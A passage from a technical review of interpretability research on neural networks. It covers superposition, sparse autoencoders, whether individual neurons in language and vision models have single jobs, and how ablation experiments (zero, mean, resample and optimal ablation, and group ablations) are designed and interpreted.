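With only a cat present, interference makes the readouts for car and tree −0.5 instead of 0. If the later layer treats negative readouts as zero, the network still recovers the cat perfectly. With a cat and a car present, their readouts fall to half their proper strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel and all three readouts are 0, so the network loses all three features.

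The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently on 1% of tokens, about 1% of the tokens with at least one concept have more than one. If each appears on half of all tokens, that share is 57%.

Real layers have far more dimensions. One layer of Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons, and two random directions of length 1 in that many dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.01 in size, compared with 0.5 here. A hundred other active concepts would together usually shift a readout by only about 0.1, so a layer could in principle hold many more concepts than it has neurons.

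Neither neuron in the example has just one job. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, and neuron 2 responds to cars and trees with opposite signs. Someone who described each neuron separately would conclude that the network was disorganized, although it represents all three concepts and a later layer can extract them.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. Two neurons could represent two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, and there are enough neurons for both, but each neuron still responds to both concepts. A neuron may also appear polysemantic only because nobody has noticed what its inputs have in common.

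### Sparse autoencoders and their costs

If concepts occupy directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It takes a list of activations a, re-expresses it as a longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild a from them:

f = ReLU(E·a + b), rebuilt a = D·f + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, D, b and c are parameters that training adjusts. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

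(squared distance between a and its rebuilt version) + λ × (sum of the features).

The second term penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. In the example, an ideal dictionary would have three features, one each for cat, car and tree, and a picture of a cat would activate only the cat feature.

In Anthropic's 2023 study, the median feature found this way scored 12 on a scale where the median neuron scored 0. Many researchers later studied features instead of neurons.

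One drawback is reconstruction error. In the three-concept example, suppose the encoder takes dot products with the three directions. A picture with both a cat and a car then gives features of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt activations are half as large as the real ones. Raising λ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction worse. The part of the activations missing from the reconstruction still affects the original model, so an explanation in terms of features leaves out that effect.

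How much that matters depends on how one measures it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing features through a model requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which could make this worse. Bushnaq argued that reporting loss on an ordinary linear scale, as most papers did, hid the damage, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly, and that nobody really knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality. Bushnaq's point applies to neurons too, since Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss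 after ablating weak activations sounds small but might represent a considerable amount of training.

A feature may also split into several when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations. A small dictionary may contain one feature for cars, while a larger one may contain separate features for taxis, racing cars and headlights. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the number of concepts a network seems to have depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

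The most awkward problem is that readable features can come from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses evidence that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, which is good practice for neurons as well as features.

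### Cammarata's rereading of InceptionV1

Cammarata helped discover the examples that made superposition convincing. His essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that he and his colleagues misread them. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

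If the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, it should respond to V shapes that belong to neither, and respond less to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. The superposition reading doesn't make these predictions. If they hold, the neuron has one job, but that job may not match a concept anyone is looking for. An engineer who used the neuron to detect cars would get false alarms from cats.

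The original example of superposition was a different one, a feature for cars that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In the next layer, the feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They inferred that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. When Cammarata re-examined the example, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. The superposition account needs something like the readouts in the table above, so their absence is strong evidence against it in this case. He says it was the only example he ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

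Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. He judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost none in that layer of the original InceptionV1. He now blames the earlier result on problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained after retraining, because the number of neurons hadn't grown.

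He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a reader's summary of the essay, reports that layers Cammarata restricted to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the network already had.

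These are good tests of the idea that a network short of neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts, although Cammarata himself did much of the judging. It is less clear how far they apply to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, whereas a language model must handle almost everything people write about, and so may have far more concepts per neuron.

### Recursive generalization

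For language models, Cammarata's main explanation of apparent mixtures is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends its response from one input to related ones, and then from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron respond to, say, "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" would reasonably call it polysemantic, because the connection is obvious only if you know that "diy" came in between.

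Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one neuron to respond to very different texts, but the combination can be arbitrary only under superposition. If neurons develop by recursive generalization, an investigator who knows some of a neuron's responses has a good idea where to look for the rest. Copies of the model saved during training can also show whether some responses developed from others. Cammarata tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they had come to respond to reasonable, closely related things.

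A chain of associations can link almost any two things. "Cat" leads to "Jaguar" and "Jaguar" to "car", so a generous judge could call even the most famous polysemantic neuron a case of recursive generalization. A fair test would mix real neurons with artificial ones made by pairing random concepts, and ask judges who can't tell which is which whether each neuron's responses are related. If they also found links in most of the artificial neurons, the links in real ones would be little evidence that those neurons have one job. Training records are better evidence, because a plausible explanation of "diy" would be wrong if the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy".

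### What the 90% counts

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many of these also have minor jobs related to the main one. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, and that he and his colleagues found much the same in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

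A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both positive and negative activations has two. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs push the output in opposite directions, but it gives a more favourable result than counting neurons. A neuron that responds to tax law when positive and to birdsong when negative counts as two poles with one main job each, although most people would say the neuron has two unrelated jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job for each sign.

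The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Lowering the threshold therefore changes its classification from one job to several related jobs. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related responses and seldom makes a legible neuron unintelligible. In the small samples he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

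Just as a high threshold can make a neuron seem clean, a limitation in the audit tool can make one seem polysemantic. The tool listed some apparently unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Another question is what counts as one job, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. Cammarata doesn't think the answer matters much, and treats the percentages as a rough guide to a network's state. That seems right for deciding whether neurons are worth studying at all, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs to know about a particular rare behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B has about 917,000 poles, and if the same shares held there, between 18,000 and 37,000 of them would not be understood. The percentages don't measure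 how much those poles affect the output.

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, instead counted each neuron's jobs by grouping its activations into modes according to how earlier neurons cause them and how later neurons use the result. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one with by far the largest causal effect, but some were polysemantic. It is harder to get this result through generous labelling than when counting by the theme of the texts, though someone still has to decide when two activations belong to the same mode.

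Nobody outside Goodfire has published a test of the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of it.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic, started from the neuron's output. A neuron can add only one vector to the residual stream, scaled or reversed, whatever activates it. They therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour.

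To interpret output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool from Anthropic's interpretability team. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how a small change in each entry of one vector changes each entry of another. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average to translate a vector inside the model into words. Unlike the dot product with a token's stored vector, the J-lens accounts for the effects of later layers.

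A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Such cases should be common if neurons routinely wrote arbitrary mixtures of concepts into the residual stream, as a simple reading of superposition suggests.

The words "at once" limit the result. A neuron that contributes one concept with positive activations and an unrelated one with negative activations would not count, because it never contributes both together. Nor does the measure register a single contribution that later layers use for different purposes in different contexts, as they might with the neuron for full stops in OpenAI's example. The 1% is therefore not a stricter version of Cammarata's 2% to 4%:

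| Work | What it counts | How it judges a job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Neuron poles | Mostly by the text that activates them | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | By their causes and later use | Most have one mode or one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases | By the concepts the neuron adds | About 1% or fewer add two unrelated concepts at once |

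Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the J-lens's average. They built a version that discards the worst of these and filters out spurious words. The average can also miss an effect that a neuron has only in unusual contexts.

Shone and Dunlap answered two other objections to studying neurons. One was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, so a direction meaning "Texas" in an early layer might mean something else later, and nobody could then relate neurons in different layers. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers.

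The other objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, turned out to be right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is still readable. Suppose ten neurons with perfectly clear descriptions each add 1 to the logit of "John", and the next-best answer is 6 behind. Removing any five of them leaves "John" in the lead, so a clear description of one neuron doesn't mean that the answer depends on it.

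The Anthropic work usefully supports Goodfire's position because it comes from a different organisation and uses a different measure. It is stronger evidence for the claim that neurons are mostly readable than for Cammarata's explanation of why, because a neuron can have one clear effect on the output whether or not its inputs developed by recursive generalization.

### The objections, and Goodfire's interest

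Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of three sceptics whose views appear in the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, he described the field's pace of innovation as incredible and its success stories as rapidly increasing. "Hunch" is a fair word for the essay's broadest claims about language models, but less fair for the retrained versions of InceptionV1. The papers by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap have since supplied measurements.

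Another of the sceptics, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. His figure can be right even if 90% of poles have one main job, because knowing how many parts have a simple description is different from knowing how the model works. For scale, the agreement circuit, one of the better-understood mechanisms in a language model, has 18 neurons, or 0.014% of those in Pythia-1b. The leading companies' models are much larger, and their designs are secret. testingthewaters finds it reasonable to expect that some of Goodfire's work would transfer to them, but notes that outsiders can't know.

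Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. His team had already changed its aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular safety problems directly, with measurable progress. For researchers who work that way, more legible neurons matter only if they make some task easier. Cammarata's standard is different, and the evidence so far is more about legibility than usefulness.

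Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells products for language models and the life sciences, and an interpretability company is worth more if people are confident that outsiders can understand models. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to replications by people outside the company, especially where a result depends on someone's judgement that two things are related. It doesn't make the findings wrong, and Cammarata is partly correcting his own earlier research.

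### What legible neurons would settle

If most neurons do have one job, researchers can study them directly, without training a sparse autoencoder, choosing the size of its dictionary or worrying about what its reconstruction leaves out. Arora and colleagues had already weakened the case for using sparse autoencoders by finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the autoencoders' features. Neuron descriptions would also be easier to check, since anyone with the model's weights can measure the same neurons.

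Finding a clear job for every neuron in a layer would not show that concepts exist only in single neurons, because particular combinations of activations could carry further information that descriptions of single neurons would miss. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question and that his findings are not a full solution.

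Descriptions of what individual neurons respond to would not reveal how the network combines their activations. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 when the text concerns Texas and 0 otherwise, and another has an activation of 1 when the next word should be a capital city and 0 otherwise. A third neuron adds the two activations and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both conditions hold, which would help the model produce "Austin". With a threshold of 0.5, it is active when either holds, so it responds to any text about Texas and before the name of any capital. The descriptions of the first two neurons are the same in both cases. A prompt that activates both of them also activates the third at either threshold, so an investigator would have to switch one of the first two off to tell the difference.

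## Switching off a unit and measuring the effect

Suppose the Texas neuron and the capital-city neuron are both active, and a researcher sets the Texas neuron to zero. The third neuron's total drops from 2 to 1, so the neuron turns off if its threshold is 1.5 and stays active if its threshold is 0.5. Similarly, in ablation experiments on real models, researchers run the model on an input, run it again with a unit's activation replaced, and compare the outputs. The result depends on the replacement value and on which output they measure, and published experiments differ on both.

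### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a neuron adds twice its activation to the logit of the correct answer. Its activation is 1.5 on the input of interest, so it contributes 3.0 to the logit in the intact model. Its activation is 1.0 on average over many inputs and 0.5 on a contrasting input.

| Method | Replacement value | Contribution left | Contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
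| Mean ablation | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Resampling from the contrasting input | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Zero ablation measures everything the neuron contributes on this input, which can exaggerate how much that contribution depends on the input. Zeroing a neuron with an activation of 1.5 on every input would also lower the output by 3.0, although the neuron only adds a constant and carries no information about the text. Mean ablation would give 0 for such a neuron, because it measures the effect of the activation differing from its mean.

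Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, normally one drawn at random, and researchers average the effect over many draws. In this example the average would be 1.0, the same as for mean ablation, because the logit is linear in the activation. In a real network, later layers make this relationship nonlinear, and the two methods give different results.

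When researchers choose the other input deliberately, resampling becomes activation patching, which measures how much of the difference between two inputs passes through the neuron. If the inputs are "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", a neuron for furniture has the same value on both, unlike a neuron for plural subjects. Patching the furniture neuron would therefore have no effect, even if the model depended on it for something else.

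Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that these methods cause two kinds of damage at once. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. But the new value may also give later layers false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never normally produces. Resampling supplies a real value, but that value may conflict with other activations, as when one neuron signals a singular subject while others still signal a plural one. Training doesn't prepare a model for such combinations, so its output may get worse for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

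Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the activation fixed at a, output of the intact model),

where L measures how far apart two predictions are and the average runs over the inputs of a task. No other method whose replacement value is independent of the input can do less damage. Any such method puts in either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't do better on average than the best constant. If mean ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must come from spoofing, because both methods delete all the information the unit carried about the input.

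Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. On this task, then, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from misleading values. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to patching from a sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

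Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. Researchers have to search for the constant, usually starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 training steps for each component, which would be slow for half a million neurons. The best constant also depends on the task's inputs. If every test sentence had a plural subject, the least harmful constant for a neuron that detects plural subjects would be its usual value on those sentences, so the neuron would seem useless. Mean ablation has the same weakness if researchers take the mean over those sentences.

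Fixing units at zero sometimes does less damage than fixing them at their mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, which tested networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Activations in these networks couldn't go below zero, and if many units were inactive on most images, zero may have been more typical than the mean.

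### Choosing what to measure

An ablation that lowers the correct answer's logit by 3.0 may or may not change the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer leads its only serious rival by 6.0. After the ablation, it still leads by 3.0, so accuracy doesn't change, although the answer's probability falls from 99.8% to 95.3%. If the initial lead were 2.0, the same ablation would make the model answer incorrectly. If the neuron also adds 3.0 to the rival's logit, removing it leaves the lead unchanged, and a researcher who tracked only the correct answer's logit would report an effect that makes no difference to the choice. The experiments on "is" and "are" avoid this problem because they compare the two verb forms.

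An average over many kinds of input can hide a large effect on a few of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit in an image network that is selective for beds. Ablating it made the network much worse at recognizing classes in which beds matter, but ablating a single unit generally had little effect on accuracy over all classes. With 200 classes, for example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 30% on one class lowers the average by a quarter of a percentage point.

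The measured effect also depends on what researchers compare the ablated model's predictions with. Li and Janson compare them with the intact model's predictions, so any change counts as damage. If researchers compare them with the correct answers instead, removing a unit can also improve the score.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, meaning that the behaviour suffers without it. To test whether the unit is sufficient, researchers take an input on which the behaviour doesn't occur, insert the unit's activation from an input on which it does, and check whether the behaviour appears.

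Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ran both tests on attention heads. Their target prompt E contains a record with a website's name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. The control prompt C contains the same record but asks for the website's category. If y is the first token of the correct answer to E, then

necessity = log p(y | E) − log p(y | E, with the head's output from C),

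sufficiency = log p(y | C, with the head's output from E) − log p(y | C).

A unit can be necessary for another unit's activity without being sufficient, or the reverse. With a threshold of 1.5, the Texas neuron is necessary for the third neuron's activity but not sufficient, because the capital-city neuron must be active too. With a threshold of 0.5, either neuron alone can activate the third, so the Texas neuron is sufficient but not necessary when both are active. An investigator who ablated only one neuron at a time would then see the third neuron stay active and wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

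Even a very selective neuron may not be enough to make its concept appear in the output. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) held the activations of the MLP neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris at a fixed value, one neuron at a time. The output got worse, but the concept didn't appear. By contrast, a steering vector built from sentences about Paris added the Eiffel Tower to an otherwise neutral story.

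The neurons were also less selective than they first seemed. In one model, their responses to the concept and to other text differed by about 6 standard deviations on the sentences Wu and colleagues used to select them, but by only about 2 on new sentences. Single neurons can sometimes redirect an answer, as the "is" neuron did in the questions about state capitals, but a neuron that responds strongly won't necessarily do so.

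### Early doubts about selective units

Doubts about whether selective units matter arose earlier, in work on image recognition. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit in three networks a selectivity index that compared its mean activation on the class that activated it most with its mean activation on all other classes. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the loss on test images. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this loss was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

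Loss over all classes is a poor measure for a unit that serves one class, as the bed example shows. That experiment was a direct reply to Morcos and colleagues, and it confirmed their finding that average damage is small. The large effects on particular classes only partly support the intuitive view that a unit matters for the class it is selective for, because the affected class wasn't always that one.

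Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out a limit that a better output measure wouldn't remove. Ablation takes a unit away from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, they trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

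Leavitt and Morcos used a parameter, α, that penalises selectivity when negative and rewards it when positive. Reducing selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by more than 2%. In another network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% of test accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved into combinations of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared.

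*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that class selectivity may mislead anyone trying to understand a network. The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because a network that could have worked without selective units may still use the ones it has.

Leavitt and Morcos describe mixed early results on language networks. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. The same year, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" and got ambiguous results.

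### Response and effect in language models

A neuron can respond strongly but have little effect on the output, because its effect also depends on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the neuron's activation. Setting a neuron to zero changes the output by roughly its activation times its gradient. In the example at the start, that is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the estimate is exact because the relationship is a straight line. Many attribution methods rank neurons by similar products. Ranking by activation alone would place a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 above one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2, although the first contributes a twentieth as much.

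*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B, looking for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese. An older method, LAPE, selects neurons by how likely they are to be active on text in each language. CRANE selects them by relevance, an attribution score computed by passing the output's value back through the layers. Le and Li set each group of neurons to zero, did the same with random groups of equal size, and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the language each group was selected for.

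| Language | Intact model | Without neurons chosen by activation | Without neurons chosen by relevance | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 | 42.5 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 22.3 | 36.0 |

Removing the neurons chosen by activation made almost no difference, and removing random neurons did more damage in all three languages. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the reason, because when GPT-4o graded written answers instead, removing the neurons chosen by activation lowered the English grade only slightly, and the Chinese and Vietnamese grades rose.

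Removing the neurons chosen by relevance did more damage, as expected, since relevance is itself an estimate of effect. But these neurons are less specific to one language than their labels suggest. Removing the "English" neurons also lowered the Vietnamese score by 9.1 points, and removing the "Vietnamese" ones lowered the English score by 10.6. Removing the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese less than removing random neurons did. The size of the effect in Vietnamese is also hard to judge, because guessing among four options already gives 25%.

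Wu and colleagues found that the way neurons are ranked can determine which language appears to have its own neurons. In 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, set the top fraction to zero and measured the loss on 12 new sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they instead ranked the neurons of nine models by the difference in activation between the languages, each result held in seven.

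For English, the activation ranking found an effect that attribution mostly missed, roughly the reverse of what Le and Li found, so neither ranking can replace ablation. The two projects used different models and activation rankings, and they measured different outputs. Loss reflects small changes in the probability of every token, while a multiple-choice score changes only when the model picks another option.

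Kadir and colleagues made a similar comparison inside attention heads. They ranked single entries of a head's output vector, which they call neurons although these are not MLP neurons. One ranking used ablation, measured by the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. The other used information gain,

gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) × H(Y | b),

where Y is whether a prompt asks for network information or for ordinary arithmetic, b runs over eight ranges of the entry's value, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is high if knowing the value makes it easy to tell which kind of prompt the model is reading.

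The same entry came first in the rankings for one of the five models. In three others, the top entries differed but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads. Comparing only the top entries is a demanding test, since two nearly equal entries could easily swap places. Still, in Qwen3-8B the top entry by ablation identified requests for network information with only 54% accuracy, while the whole head reached 99.5%. An entry can apparently affect the answer more than its neighbours do and still be a poor indicator of the task.

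Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) report the most surprising mismatch in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, but the evidence for it is weak. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and found neurons selective for the agent of a sentence, the one who performs the action. They set these neurons' weights to zero, trained the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and compared their scores with those of intact models. Removing the neurons lowered the score on agent questions by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones, the bigger of which has 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

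Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the rest of the network could have adapted during the training after the removal. The largest model scored only 9.6% on agent questions when intact, so some of its gain may reflect a poor baseline. Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the ablation on existing models, with five runs each and no training afterwards. The damage shrank from 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.8 in the larger one. In Pythia, a loss of 8.3 points at 70 million parameters became a gain of 0.5 at 410 million, well within the margin of error. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. These results support the view that agent-selective neurons matter less in larger models, but not that removing them helps.

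### Neurons that recur across models

A neuron's response can also be a good guide to its effect. Huang and colleagues found that neurons whose activations tracked a concept accounted for most of the causal effect in GPT-2 XL's first layer. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found a large effect for neurons they selected by response alone, with no particular concept in mind.

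In one experiment, researchers ran two separately trained models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2, on the same text and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Dravid and colleagues call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's closest match. Of Pythia's 36,864 neurons, 2,672 (about 7%) had such a match in GPT-2. Setting all of these to zero sharply raised Pythia's perplexity, the exponential of its loss. Zeroing each of five control sets, which had the same number of other neurons in every layer, raised it far less.

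Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of limited capacity. In this model, the features that help prediction most get neurons largely to themselves, so separately trained networks end up with similar neurons for them. Less important features share neurons in ways that differ from network to network. This would also explain why recurrence could be a better predictor of importance than selectivity for Vietnamese or for agents. Researchers chose those categories, and the network's computation may not be organised around them.

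Differences in activation size may also contribute to the result. Setting a neuron with large activations to zero tends to do more damage whatever it responds to, and Dravid and colleagues matched the controls by layer, which doesn't ensure that their activations are equally large. Mean ablation, or controls with similar activations, would help separate the explanations. The test also covers only one small model. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models, because doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by only about 1.4 to 1.6.

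A neuron's response can be useful even when nobody knows how the neuron affects the model's output. Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, which works whether or not Pythia uses that neuron to write JavaScript. The neuron scored 0.98, where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that was active on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

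### What a single-unit effect permits one to conclude

If patching a neuron lowers the correct answer's lead by 2.0, then this model's output on this input depended on the difference between the neuron's original value and its replacement. Researchers can also test the resulting prediction that the same replacement will have a similar effect on similar inputs that they didn't use to choose the neuron.

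The effect may not be specific to the task, because some units matter to almost everything a model does, as the first layer's MLP seems to in Pythia-1b. To screen these out, Kadir and colleagues subtracted the average damage on three control tasks from the damage on the target task, so a head that the model needs equally for every question would score zero. They also discarded heads that responded to network vocabulary when the prompt contained no record. In both Gemma models, a detector built on the remaining heads still flagged every request for an IP address in prompts without a record. The heads' outputs probably reflected the wording of the question as well as the retrieval of an answer.

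The effect of ablating a neuron does not establish what the neuron represents. A neuron that raises the logit of "Austin" could carry information about Texas, capitals or words that begin with "A", and ablating it on one prompt would have the same effect in each case. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by changing one property of the prompt at a time, but they then need to measure the neuron's responses as well as its effects.

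Finding no effect supports even weaker conclusions. The replacement may have been close to the original value, or the measure may have averaged over too many kinds of input. Another neuron may carry the same information, later units may partly make up for the loss, or the effect of one neuron may be too small to detect. The result shows that this replacement had no measurable effect on these inputs, but not that the model doesn't use the neuron.

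## Switching off groups of units and reading the damage

Ablating a single neuron often has no measurable effect, so researchers also ablate hundreds or thousands at once. Most of these experiments test whether different abilities depend on different parts of a model, as they partly do in the human brain. Large models seem to be organized this way to a degree. But a list of the neurons that an ability depends on doesn't explain how the model exercises that ability, and the list itself can be misleading.

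### Choosing a group and a comparison

Researchers choose a group of units, either by contrast (the units respond differently to two kinds of input) or by attribution. They ablate the whole group and test the model on the task they are studying and on unrelated tasks. Then they repeat the tests with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

The unrelated tasks show whether the damage is specific. The random groups show how much damage to expect from removing that many units of any kind. Matching the layers matters because some layers, such as the first MLP layer in Pythia-1b, are more fragile than others.

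Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, followed most of this procedure to look for neurons specific to one programming language. They scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of its gradient, and they counted some units in attention blocks as neurons. They assigned a neuron to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They then set each group to zero and gave the model three attempts at each of a set of programming problems. Their random groups matched the chosen ones in size, but apparently not in spread over layers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

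| Neurons removed | Number | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| Go group | 315 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Random | 315 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| JavaScript group | 1,148 | 36.0 | 23.2 |
| Random | 1,148 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| Python group | 4,656 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Random | 4,656 | 31.1 | 37.2 |

Removing the Go group nearly ended the model's ability to write Go but did not harm its JavaScript. Removing the JavaScript group hurt JavaScript but not Go. The first result alone could mean only that Go is easier to disrupt, since the model was worse at it to begin with, but the two results together show that neither language is simply more fragile. This pattern, in which damage to each of two parts impairs a different ability and spares the other, is called a double dissociation.

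The reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. People with injuries confined to the brain's language areas can have severe trouble with language and still do arithmetic or work out what somebody else believes. That alone might mean language is more easily disrupted. Patients who kept their language but lost these other abilities would be much stronger evidence for separate systems.

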